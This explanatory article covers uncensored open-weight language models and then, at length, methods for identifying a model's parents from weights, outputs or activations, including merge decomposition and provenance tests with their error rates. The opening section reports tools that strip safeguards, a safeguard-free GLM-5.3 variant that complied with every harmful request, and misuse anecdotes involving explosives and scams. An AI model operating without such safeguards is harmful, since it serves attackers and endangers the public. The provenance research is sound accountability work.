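Some security researchers defend uncensored models. In WYSU's report, Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says they can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, says police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. The developer of a program that removes safeguards objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. Ordinary users also complain that chatbots refuse innocuous requests.

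An attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why refusals frustrate security teams. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, writes that the company first tried and failed to analyse the attack with commercial models. According to the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), the company turned to an open-weight model after a commercial one refused. The incident is a good argument for giving defenders a model they can run themselves, but a weaker one for removing safeguards, because neither account describes GLM 5.2 as uncensored.

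Fiction seems to be a more common purpose than security work. Lin and colleagues searched the models' metadata for declared uses and found 3,446 models for explicit role-play, 2,369 for explicit storytelling and 413 for offensive cybersecurity. They list all three as malicious functions. Many users would regard the first two as adult fiction, but that does not excuse some of the role-play, which involved child sexual abuse.

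Evidence of other misuse is mostly anecdotal, because the models run on private computers where nobody else sees the requests. WYSU reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack. On a cybercrime forum, one user recommended a safeguard-removal program to another who wanted help with scam calls. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build one.

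The potential harm also grows as the underlying models become more capable. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. In separate tests, a version without safeguards complied with every harmful request. In October 2026 Hugging Face removed one GLM-5.3 derivative that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking, but left similar models by the same uploader online and did not explain the difference. Cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks offering ready-made models to everyone creates an additional risk.

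## Recovering a merge's parents from its weights

When an uploader does not name a merge's parents, comparing the merge's weights with those of other models usually identifies the base model. Identifying the fine-tunes that went into the merge is harder, because their weights differ only slightly from one another and someone first has to guess which candidates to compare.

### Why training preserves ancestry

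Pretraining starts from random weights, which set an arbitrary order for the units in each layer. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) explains why later training preserves that order. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error. Reordering the units changes neither the output nor the error, so training doesn't push the weights toward a different order.

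This argument holds exactly only for idealised training. AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, which could cause some drift. But Zhang and Goldstein's method still matched models even after they had been trained on trillions of additional tokens (words or parts of words).

They also checked whether shared training data could produce a false match. They trained four small models, one for each combination of two random starts and two datasets, and the weights matched only between models with the same start. A fingerprint is a compact set of measurements for testing whether two models are related. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) also reports that models with different random starts did not converge on the same fingerprint, even when they trained on identical data in an identical order. This matters because many unrelated models on a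 hub learn from the same popular datasets.

### Direction, spread and singular values

The most direct measurement treats each model's weights as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between two models' vectors. In *HuRef*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared Meta's LLaMA-7B with ten of its descendants and with four independently trained models of the same size. The cosines were 0.9958 to 0.9998 for the descendants and 0.0095 to 0.0151 for the independent models.

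One of those descendants had trained on a further 20 gigabytes of Chinese text and still scored 0.9974. But *REEF* (2024) reports that the measure failed for WizardMath-7B, a fine-tune of Llama 2 on only 1.8 billion tokens. The amount of training data therefore doesn't reliably indicate how far the weights have moved.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to remove the resemblance by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B with an extra penalty on the cosine similarity between its weights and the original's. By the time the similarity had fallen to 0.97, the average benchmark score had dropped from 62.5 to 40.3, and at 0.87 the model's performance was close to chance.

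Rearranging the weights takes much less work. In the earlier network with two hidden units, swapping them turns (3, −1) into (−1, 3), and the cosine between the two is −0.6. *HuRef* avoids this problem by multiplying matrices that always act as a pair, so a change to one cancels the compensating change to the other. On these products, the descendants scored at least 0.91 and the independent models at most 0.03. The name is short for "human-readable fingerprint", because the method turns the products into a picture of a dog, and related models produce similar pictures.

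A second measurement, from Yoon, Chun and colleagues' *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), uses only the standard deviation of the weights in each of a layer's four attention matrices. Computed for every layer, these values form four curves, one for each type of matrix. The researchers rescale each curve to the same mean and variance and correlate it with the corresponding curve of another model, stretching the shorter curve if the models differ in depth.

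The method works across different architectures, but it discards nearly all the information in the weights. If one model's spreads are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 in three layers and another's are 0.04, 0.06 and 0.10, the correlation between the two sets of spreads is exactly 1, even if no individual weights correspond.

A third option is to compare singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input along each of its main directions. They stay the same when someone reorders or rotates the weights. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, found that Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 7B have closely matching singular values, while those of Llama 3.1 8B look different. The Qwen models differ in size and neither is a fine-tune of the other, so a match can come from a shared training recipe as well as from shared weights.

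Chen and colleagues report that their score separates unrelated models from models in the same series better than the spread measure does. The score for each layer is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. That sum equals the sum of the squared weights, so if the weights average about zero, the score is the spread times a constant. The improvement may therefore come from including the feed-forward matrices, which Yoon and colleagues left out of their main score.

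*AWM*, a method that matches the weight matrices of two models, gives a low score to two models from the same series. Someone tracing a merge wants a low score here because neither model could be the other's parent, though Chen and colleagues count it as a weakness of the method.

### The Pangu dispute and the need for a background

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE. Huawei's report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), describes it as a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small fraction of its weights for each token. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted the paper by Yoon and colleagues on GitHub. The paper argued that Huawei had built Pangu from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling, which means copying an ordinary model's weights into a mixture-of-experts model and training it further.

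The evidence was an average correlation of 0.927 between the two models' spread curves across the four attention matrices, with individual correlations from 0.867 to 0.973. Huawei denied the accusation on 5 July, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The company said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend hardware, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. By then the analysis had disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained.

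A correlation of 0.927 is good evidence that two models are related only if unrelated models rarely score that high. The scores of unrelated pairs form the background distribution. If one unrelated pair in a hundred scored above 0.927, someone who compared a model with a hundred unrelated candidates should expect one such match by chance.

Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models to provide a background. Most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7, so the Pangu result stood out. But twelve models make only 66 pairs, which aren't independent because each model appears in eleven of them. This is too little data to tell whether an unrelated pair exceeds 0.9 once in 50 times or once in 5,000. Correlations within the Qwen family also reached 0.9. The paper's other checks, on models with known parents, showed that derived models score high, which does not establish that independent ones score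 low.

zhangxinyue (2025) reported that some commenters on Chinese forums considered the spread of the weights insufficient evidence of similarity. Chen and colleagues' later tests partly support them. The spread measure gave overlapping scores to unrelated models and models of the same series, so a high score may reflect similar design and training. The overlap does not clear Huawei, because fine-tunes that really shared a base also scored high. Yoon and colleagues went much further than their evidence allowed when they accused Huawei of "fabrication in technical reporting", since a correlation cannot show what the developers knew or intended.

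Both models' weights were public and the calculation takes a few lines of code, although Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could rerun the numbers. It was harder to obtain a large background set of models that both sides accepted, including independently trained ones with similar architectures.

Comparisons of activations, the intermediate values a model computes while processing text, have the same problem. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) finds that unrelated models can reach 0.976 on a popular similarity score for activations when each has 8,192 values per input and the test uses 200 inputs, as *REEF* does. A corrected formula largely removes the bias, but without it an unrelated pair could score higher than Pangu and Qwen did on the spread measure.

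### Decomposing a merge

Similarity scores can identify a merge's family without identifying its parents. In the two-weight example, the equal average of A and B is (1.05, 2.15). Its cosine similarity is 0.994 with A, 0.995 with B and 0.99996 with the base model (1.0, 2.0). A search for the most similar model would return the base, even though only A and B went into the average.

modelDNA, the tool by Bin Adil and Aamir, therefore also looks for the mixture of candidates that best reproduces the merge. It does so without downloading whole models. The files of a model with 7 billion weights take up about 15 gigabytes, and modelDNA reads 100 to 300 megabytes of them, which takes about two minutes.

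**Sampling at fixed positions.** From each weight matrix it samples, the program reads 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights. A fixed random seed, the matrix's role, its layer and its size determine where the blocks lie. The weights' values play no part, so the program reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape. If every weight of a merge is half A and half B, every sampled weight is too. The sample therefore follows the same formula as the full model:

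y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ

Here y is the merge's sample, xᵢ is the sample from candidate i, and αᵢ is that candidate's share.

**Making the shares sum to one.** Fine-tunes of one base are so similar that many different mixtures reproduce the merge almost equally well. In the example, mixing 1 part base, −0.013 parts A and 0.073 parts B also gives (1.05, 2.15), to rounding. Requiring the shares to sum to 1 excludes this solution, whose shares sum to 1.06. The common merging methods meet this requirement exactly or nearly. Linear averaging meets it by definition. Task arithmetic does too if the base gets the remaining share, because θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ equals (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)θ₀ + λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂. SLERP comes very close when the parents are as similar as fine-tunes of one base normally are.

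**Fitting on task vectors.** With the sum fixed, the program can subtract the base's sample x₀ from everything:

y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

The differences on the right are the candidates' sampled task vectors. Task vectors from separate training runs are usually almost perpendicular, so their contributions are much easier to tell apart than those of the nearly identical full models. The program finds the shares by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors.

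In the example, the merge minus the base is (0.05, 0.15), and the task vectors are (0.2, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.4). The equations are

0.2β₁ − 0.1β₂ = 0.05
−0.1β₁ + 0.4β₂ = 0.15

Adding four times the first equation to the second gives 0.7β₁ = 0.35, so β₁ = 0.5. The first equation then gives β₂ = 0.5. The base's share is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

With only two weights, a perfect fit doesn't identify the parents, because other pairs of candidates have the same midpoint. In a real model, a few shares must reproduce about half a million sampled weights for each type of matrix, so the wrong candidates leave a large error.

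To decide whether a model is a merge, modelDNA measures how much of the error left by the best single candidate disappears when it fits a mixture. The size of this gain matters because adding a second candidate nearly always improves the fit a little, even if that candidate had nothing to do with the model. The gain is close to 1 for an exact merge, around 0.4 for a merge that someone trained further, and around 0.25 for an ordinary fine-tune that is merely related to the candidates. modelDNA classifies a model as a merge only if the gain is at least 0.30, which leaves little room for error with further-trained merges such as Marcoroni-7B-v3.

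Parents are harder to recover when the merging method treats individual weights differently. The errors from DARE's random dropping should largely average out. TIES consistently discards changes that conflict with the elected sign, so its errors may not average out, although Bin Adil and Aamir assume they do. For the TIES merge (1.2, 2.4) in the two-weight example, the equations give 1.71 parts A and 1.43 parts B, even though the merge treated both parents equally. The distortion would be much smaller for parents whose changes rarely conflict.

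### How well it works

Bin Adil and Aamir first tested whether modelDNA could find a model's base. They compared thirteen models whose publishers had documented their ancestry with eight candidate bases each. The program ranked the right base first for all thirteen. It also scored 107 pairs of models from different families, and none reached its reporting threshold, a probability of 0.90. The highest score for a wrong pair was 0.66, and the lowest score for a right pair was 0.94.

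These results are good, but the test was small. A program that found the right base only 80 per cent of the time would still get all thirteen right in about one test in eighteen. The 107 pairs also reuse the same few models, so they provide less evidence than 107 independent pairs would.

The test was also easier than finding a merge's direct parents. Only one of the thirteen models, AlphaMonarch-7B, came from a chain of merges, and the correct answer for it was its distant ancestor Mistral 7B. The researchers called the 107 wrong pairs "hard negatives", but they left out wrong candidates from the same family because these are related. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which identifies parents from models' outputs, uses a stricter benchmark of 22 models with documented direct parents. Its wrong candidates include siblings and more distant ancestors, which someone tracing a merge needs to rule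 out.

Bin Adil and Aamir then tested the decomposition on three models.

| Model | Known origin | Shares found | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B-slerp | SLERP merge of two Mistral fine-tunes, with shares that vary by layer | 0.644 and 0.356 overall | Merge |
| Monarch-7B | DARE with TIES, with shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 | 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 | Ambiguous |
| AlphaMonarch-7B | Descendant of Monarch-7B | 1.000 Monarch-7B | Single parent |

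NeuralPipe's published configuration uses the same sequences of numbers as *llama-3-base-instruct-slerp*, with opposite curves for the attention and feed-forward parts. When modelDNA fitted each layer separately, the attention shares correlated with the published curve at r = 0.999 and were never off by more than 0.048. The feed-forward shares correlated at r = 0.970, with one visible error in the first layer, where the parents were almost identical and no method could have separated their shares.

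The overall shares for NeuralPipe are much less informative. The published recipe gives each parent an average share of half across the layers, but the overall fit gives 0.644 and 0.356. The fit probably depends more on layers where the parents differ more. An auditor who saw only the overall result would think one parent had contributed nearly twice as much as the other.

For Monarch, every recovered share was within 0.011 of the published one. Guessing equal thirds would have been off by up to 0.033, so the fit recovered real detail. However, the gain was only 0.219, below the threshold for calling a model a merge. DARE had randomly dropped 40 per cent of the entries, adding noise nearly as large as the task vectors, and two of the three parents were very similar. The "ambiguous" label therefore applies only to whether Monarch is a merge of these candidates.

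### What the fit cannot recover

The biggest practical obstacle is assembling the list of candidate parents. modelDNA's reference database held only 37 base models in July 2026, so users had to supply any fine-tunes they wanted to test. Its automatic scan flags a likely merge only if it finds ancestors from two different families, so it will miss most averaged merges, whose parents normally come from one family. The scan reported AlphaMonarch only as an unresolved member of the Mistral family.

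A larger database of fingerprints would help. At two minutes per model, fingerprinting all 2.9 million repositories would take one computer about 11 years, or a thousand computers about four days. At roughly 1.5 megabytes each, the fingerprints would fill about 4.4 terabytes. The actual totals would be smaller, because many repositories contain only adapters or copies. A hub could also fingerprint each new model when it is uploaded.

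If a parent is missing from the list, the fit can be badly wrong. With B unavailable, the best fit to (1.05, 2.15) is −0.1 parts A and 1.1 parts base, even though A's true share is 0.5. This happens because the task vectors of A and B partly cancel. If they were perpendicular, as is more typical of real models, A would correctly get 0.5 and the base would wrongly get the rest. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave the program AlphaMonarch's more distant ancestors but not Monarch, it assigned 0.44 to one of them. The low gain prevented a false merge label, but a reader could easily have mistaken the 0.44 for part of a recipe.

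If a parent has been deleted, the same problem is permanent unless someone saved its weights or a fingerprint. A stored fingerprint would be enough to test whether a deleted model such as Marcoroni-7B-v3 was a parent.

A surviving quantized copy is less useful for this purpose. modelDNA compared a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B with the original and found a cosine of 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model, so such a copy can easily identify a model's family. But one Llama 2 fine-tune in the test had a cosine of 0.9998 with its base. When both cosines are converted to distances, the rounding error in the Mistral copy is about three times as large, relative to the weights, as the total change from fine-tuning Llama 2. An error that large would obscure the task vector of a lightly fine-tuned parent.

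Closely related candidates are hard to separate even when all the weights are available. If A and another candidate have nearly the same task vector, the fit can assign A's share to the other model with almost no change in error. modelDNA warns when the correlation between two task vectors exceeds 0.95. The task vectors of two of Monarch's parents had a correlation of 0.987, and such closely related parents are probably common among merges of merges.

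The weights also do not record the sequence of merges that produced a model. Merging (1.05, 2.15), the equal merge of A and B, with B in equal parts gives (0.975, 2.275). Merging one part A with three parts B gives the same model, but an accurate list of parents would name (1.05, 2.15) and B in the first case, and A and B in the second.

modelDNA rejects layer-stacking merges that change the number of layers. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which has 48 layers made from Mistral 7B's 32. Zhang and Goldstein handle this model by comparing every layer of one with every layer of the other. Their method correctly showed that SOLAR consists of Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24, so the middle 16 appear twice. Stacking may thus be easier to trace than averaging, since each copied layer still comes from a single parent.

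None of these methods can detect distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, because no weights pass between the two models. A weight comparison of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B could find its Qwen ancestor but not the DeepSeek model that supplied the training answers. The DeepSeek model is not strictly a parent, but it may have influenced the result's behaviour more than some parents of a merge do. Someone who wants to hide a parent can also rearrange the weights, which defeats three of modelDNA's four measurements but not the fourth, singular values.

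### Reconstructing whole family trees

Another approach starts with a large collection of models and works out how they all descend from one another. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, developed a method called MoTHer for this purpose:

- Measure the distance between the weights of every pair of models, and group models that are close together into families. In a test tree of 21 models, distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of parent-child links between two models.
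- Work out which model in each pair came first by counting extreme weights. These become more common during pretraining and less common during fine-tuning, so a fine-tune normally has fewer than its parent. The user has to say which kind of training each model went through.
- Find the tree with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for each link that runs against the expected order.

MoTHer works without a suspected parent, which is useful for the many models on the Hub that have no parent listed. However, the true parent must be somewhere in the collection, and the method assumes that every model has exactly one parent.

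A merge breaks that assumption and can distort the links around it. In the two-weight example, the merge (1.05, 2.15) lies 0.16 from the base and 0.29 from each parent, while B lies 0.41 from the base. The smallest tree therefore makes the merge a child of the base and B a child of the merge, when B is actually the merge's parent. MoTHer's usual penalty would be too small to prevent this. The same error could easily occur in real families, because an average lies between its parents.

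Unlike MoTHer, the Model Atlas can show a merge with several parents when the metadata lists them. Bin Adil and Aamir report that it also uses distances between weights to fill in missing links, and that both projects list undocumented merges and distillation as unsolved problems. Zhang and Goldstein's method can show that three models are related, but not which two are closest.

Tree reconstruction could find a merge's nearest relatives, and decomposition could then test whether they are its parents. Bin Adil and Aamir plan to have modelDNA suggest candidate parents automatically but had not built this by July 2026. Their public graph has 116 links among 55 models. A tree of 55 models could have at most 54 links, so the graph must include models with several parents or links between more distant relatives.

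## Statistical tests of ancestry and their error rates

Comparing weights requires the weights of both models, and a company that runs a merge behind an online service may not release them. Researchers have therefore developed tests that compare two models' outputs or activations. Most of these tests check whether the two models are more alike than unrelated models usually are. The result depends on which unrelated models are used for comparison, as in the Pangu dispute.

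### A hypothesis test on the next word

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test that needs only a model's answers. To test whether model g descends from model f, they proceed as follows:

- Give both models T unfinished sentences, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate", and record each model's most likely next token. Sentences with an obvious continuation are useless, because almost any two models agree on them.
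- Compute μ, the share of sentences on which f and g choose the same token.
- Compute the same share for g and each of m control models. These should resemble f in purpose and ability but have no part in g's ancestry.
- For each control i, test the null hypothesis μ ≤ μᵢ. Conclude that g descends from f only if μ is significantly higher than every μᵢ.

The controls are necessary because unrelated models often agree. In one of the paper's benchmarks, pairs of pretrained models chose the same token for 33 per cent of sentences on average, and GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium did so for 64 per cent.

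Each comparison uses a z-test, which in its standard form is

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2μ̄(1 − μ̄) / T),

where μ̄ is the mean of the two shares. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the true shares were equal. To allow for the number of comparisons, Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni method. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and require the k-th to be no more than 0.05/(m − k + 1). With ten controls, the smallest must be at most 0.005 and the largest at most 0.05.

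This limits to 5 per cent the risk of finding f more similar to g than every control when it is not. It does not limit the risk of wrongly calling f an ancestor, because models can be similar for other reasons, such as shared training data. Suppose f is unrelated to g but agrees with it on 42 per cent of sentences, while the closest control agrees on 40 per cent. With 1,000 sentences, z is 0.91, so the gap is not significant. With 10,000 sentences, z is 2.87 and the p-value is 0.002, so the test detects a real gap even though g does not descend from f.

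More data can therefore produce more false accusations, as the results on the two benchmarks show. Bench-A has ten popular models with 1 to 4 billion weights and ten fine-tunes of each. Bench-B has smaller models, of which 57 are pretrained, 383 are derived from them and 148 have no known parent. In the table, precision is the percentage of reported parents that were correct, and recall is the percentage of derived models whose parent the test found.

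| Sentences | Bench-A: precision | Recall | Bench-B: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 81 | 95 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 86 | 94 | 68 |
| 2,000 | 98 | 89 | 92 | 77 |

With 3,000 sentences, recall was 89 per cent on Bench-A and 82 per cent on Bench-B. Recall could not rise much further, because the true parent was the most similar model in only 93 per cent of cases on Bench-A and 89 per cent on Bench-B.

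The choice of controls mattered even more. The main results use every pretrained model in the benchmark as a control. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55 per cent on Bench-A and to below 10 per cent on Bench-B, where a programming model might be compared only with general-purpose ones.

Nikolić and colleagues report no test on merges, and their procedure for several suspects seems poorly suited to them. It picks the most similar suspect and requires it to score higher than all the other suspects and the controls. If an equal merge of models A and B agrees with A on 70 per cent of 3,000 sentences and with B on 69 per cent, the gap is not significant (z = 0.84), so the procedure reports no parent. Listing only the base model as a suspect would avoid this problem, but would identify only the merge's family.

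### Returning several ancestors

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can return more than one ancestor. It also needs only outputs, but many more of them, about 100,000 per model. For each sentence, the researchers measure the distance between g's answer and each candidate's answer. They then shuffle these distances among the candidates 1,000 times to see how close to g the closest candidate would come by chance. If the real closest candidate is closer to g than the closest one in at least 95 per cent of the shuffles, they add it to the set of likely ancestors and repeat the test on the rest. They stop when no remaining candidate passes.

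The paper proves a guarantee for this procedure:

Pr(M* ⊆ M̂) ≥ 1 − α

M* is the set of true ancestors among the candidates, M̂ is the set returned, and α is the accepted error rate, here 0.05. In one experiment with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the returned set contained both in 96 per cent of cases and had 2.1 members on average.

The guarantee covers only missed ancestors, so it does not protect an author from being wrongly accused. A procedure that always returned every candidate would satisfy it. It also holds only as the number of sentences grows without limit. The proof defines the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest expected distance to g, which assumes that no unrelated model is closer and that all the ancestors are equally close. However, Qiu and colleagues found that models resemble their parents more than their grandparents. The experimental results are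 therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

Those results come from fine-tunes. The paper mentions merging as a reason to look for several ancestors, but in its benchmark of 455 models, the models with two ancestors have a parent and a grandparent in one chain. The other candidates were random models with no recorded relation to g, so most of them probably came from other families. Someone tracing a merge has to distinguish its parents from other fine-tunes of the same base, which is harder. Even in this benchmark, larger candidate pools caused more errors for models with one ancestor. The researchers attribute this to similar models, such as those from the same family.

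The joint test addresses a weakness of testing candidates one at a time. If each test has a 2 per cent chance of a false match and the errors are independent, a model with no parent among 50 candidates has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false match. On Bench-A, the accuracy of Qiu and colleagues' method stayed above 95 per cent as the number of candidates grew, while the error rates of four earlier methods rose.

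The p-value has been proposed as a "non-infringement score" in disputes. A high p-value shows only that no candidate parent stood out. This could happen because the real parent was missing from the list of candidates, so the score cannot establish that a model is original.

### Comparing internal activations

An auditor who can run a model locally can compare its activations as well as its answers. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, presents *REEF* as a way to recognise derived models after fine-tuning, pruning (the removal of some weights) or merging. The method gives two models the same 200 questions and records each model's activations at layer 18. For each model, it builds a table of how similar every pair of questions looks to that model, and then compares the tables:

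CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖)

K and L are the two tables after centring, and CKA stands for centred kernel alignment. Reordering the units inside a layer makes a direct comparison of weights fail, but it leaves the tables unchanged and so does not affect the method.

The bias in this activation score came up in connection with the Pangu dispute. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* shows that independently pretrained models can look related even after the bias is corrected. Seven such models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 with one another, although *REEF* treats only scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated. The same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46, so much of the similarity seems to come from training. Models trained on similar text probably learn to group questions in similar ways.

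In a larger test with the original formula and the 0.5 threshold, *REEF* labeled all 98 related pairs as matches, but also all 672 unrelated pairs. A higher threshold would reduce the false matches, but the scores of related and unrelated pairs would still overlap. Even with the corrected formula, the base version of Qwen3 1.7B scored higher with Qwen2.5 7B (0.685), which the researchers class as unrelated, than with its own Instruct version (0.674).

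*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* proposes an alternative fingerprint based on how activations change from layer to layer. For each of 200 inputs, it records three numbers at every layer: the size of the layer's change relative to its input, how much that ratio differs from the previous layer's, and the total distance moved since the first layer. If h is the list of activations before a layer and h′ the list after it, the first number is ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖. All three numbers depend only on lengths, so reordering units does not change them. The fingerprint takes up less than 0.3 megabytes.

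With a threshold of 0.5, this method correctly classified all 98 related and all 672 unrelated pairs. The test included merges, but it counted all models in the same family as related. For example, a fine-tune of a base model counted as a relative of the Instruct version. The perfect score therefore shows that the method recognised families in this test, but not that it can find a model's parents.

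The researchers also compared one merge, EvoLLM-JP-7B, with its three parents. The last column of the table gives each method's average score for unrelated models in the larger test. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares models' attention patterns on pairs of prompts with conflicting meanings.

| Method | Merge and its three parents | Average unrelated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of weights | 0.999 | 0.03 |
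| *REEF* | 0.89 to 0.93 | 0.73 |
| *AttnDiff* | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Layer-to-layer changes | 0.80 to 0.81 | 0.25 |

Every method gives the three parents nearly equal scores. The results do not include a score for a fourth fine-tune, from the same family but left out of the merge. If that model also scored 0.80, the layer-to-layer method would have identified the family but not the parents.

For the same three parents, *AttnDiff* reports *REEF* scores 0.04 to 0.05 higher than those in the table, so a threshold taken from one laboratory may not suit another's measurements. The paper also covers FuseLLM-7B, which combines three models at the level of their outputs. It scores 0.80 and 0.79 with two of its sources, OpenLLaMA and MPT, only slightly above the 0.75 average for unrelated models.

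### Which of two related models came first

Similarity is the same in both directions, so a high score cannot show which model is the parent. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third relative, the witness, to find the direction. The method needs the weights of all three models.

In the two-weight example from the first section, the base is (1.0, 2.0), A is (1.2, 1.9) and B is (0.9, 2.4). From the base, the directions to A and B have a cosine of −0.65. From A, the directions to the base and B have a cosine of 0.84, because both include undoing A's fine-tuning. The rule is to take the model with the lower cosine as the parent, which correctly identifies the base here. In real language models, the cosine averaged 0.02 from the parent and 0.55 from the child.

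Li and colleagues tested the rule on 176 language models in 16 families. With one witness, the rule gave the right direction for 95.3 per cent of parent–child pairs. This rose to 99.4 per cent when they averaged over all available witnesses. MoTHer's rule, which counts extreme weights, was right for 74.4 per cent.

Li and colleagues also made their own merges, combining two fine-tunes of one base with TIES or SLERP. With one witness, the rule correctly placed the base before the merge in 96 to 97 per cent of cases. They did not test the rule on a merge and its parents, where it would probably reverse the order. An equal average of A and B lies midway between them. With B as the witness, the cosine is −1 at the merge, because A and B lie in opposite directions from it, and 1 at A, because the merge and B lie in the same direction. The merge has the lower value, so the rule makes it A's parent.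 Using the base as the witness gives the same error, with 0.65 for the merge and 0.84 for A.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell which model descends from which without access to their weights. The method needs the probability a model assigns to a given answer, which some online services report. Fine-tuning makes a model's training answers more probable, and later fine-tunes inherit much of the increase. If someone trains a model on mathematics and then trains the result on translation, the final model improves on its parent only in translation, but on the original model in both mathematics and translation.

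Their main method gives each possible parent f of model m a score:

s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δₘᵢₙ|)

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are m's two largest per-task gains over f in average log-probability, and δₘᵢₙ is its smallest gain, or its largest loss if it does worse than f on any task. A comparison with a true parent should show one large gain and little other change. The method then finds the tree with the highest total score.

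Ogawa and colleagues trained 25 trees of seven or nine models and found the right parent for 74 per cent of models using the training examples, and for 55.8 per cent using similar but unseen examples. Always naming the root as the parent would have been right for 32 per cent. They exclude merges because the method allows only one parent per model. It also requires a list of all the tasks used in training and a complete set of the models in the tree. When they used weights instead, a tree based on the distances between models recovered every link but not its direction, so their original method is mainly useful when the weights are unavailable.

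### Who supplies the right answers

Ogawa and colleagues knew the true parents because they had trained the models themselves. The other benchmarks rely largely on what uploaders declare. They therefore measure accuracy mostly on models whose uploaders named a parent, although the tests are meant to find parents that uploaders did not name. Uploaders who hide a parent may have changed their models more, so recall could be lower for those models.

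Missing labels can also make a test look worse than it is. If the test finds a real parent that the uploader left out, the benchmark counts a false positive. For example, Qiu and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B among their pretrained models, although it is another Qwen descendant. Some of the errors that Li and colleagues report involve OpenThinker-Agent-v1 and OpenThinker-Agent-v1-SFT, which their benchmark treats as separate fine-tunes of one base. The names suggest that one is a further-trained version of the other, and their changes from the base have a cosine similarity of 0.9985, so the label may be wrong rather than the test.

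For Bench-B, Nikolić and colleagues sometimes inferred a parent from similar weights when the uploader had named none. This favours fine-tunes whose weights changed little, which are also the easiest for an output test to recognise, so the measured recall is probably too high. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by making their own fine-tunes and merges, as Li and colleagues did for their merge experiment, though such models may be tidier than those on a hub.

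### From a match to an accusation

Suppose a hub tests 100,000 models, of which 1,000 hide a parent, and the test has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. It will wrongly accuse about 990 of the 99,000 innocent models. If it also finds 900 of the 1,000 hidden parents, only 48 per cent of its accusations are correct. In general,

share of accusations that are correct = r·h / (r·h + f·(1 − h)),

where h is the share of models that hide a parent, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. The table uses the same hub and a recall of 90 per cent.

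| False-positive rate | False accusations | Correct share of accusations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1% | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 90% |

This is why precision measured on a benchmark does not apply to a hub. In Bench-B, 72 per cent of the models outside the pretrained group had a known parent, compared with 1 per cent in this example.

The best available estimate of the false-positive rate comes from Li and colleagues, who ran the next-token test on their own collection. The test found 146 of 160 true pairs and made one false match among 2,400 unrelated pairs, a rate of 0.04 per cent. At that rate, comparing each innocent model with one suspect would produce about 41 false accusations. Comparing each with 100 suspects would produce about 4,000, if the errors were independent. The estimate is based on a single error, and every unrelated pair matched a fine-tune with a base model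 from another family, so it does not show how often the test would identify the wrong fine-tune within a family. The test of layer-to-layer changes made no errors in 672 pairs, but even that result is compatible with a rate of about 0.45 per cent, which would mean some 440 false accusations with one suspect.

A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first's. Two independent tests, each with a 1 per cent false positive rate, would together leave about 10 false accusations instead of 990. But two tests that measure how similarly models behave are likely to make the same mistakes, for instance when models share training data, so it is safer to combine an output test with a comparison of weights.

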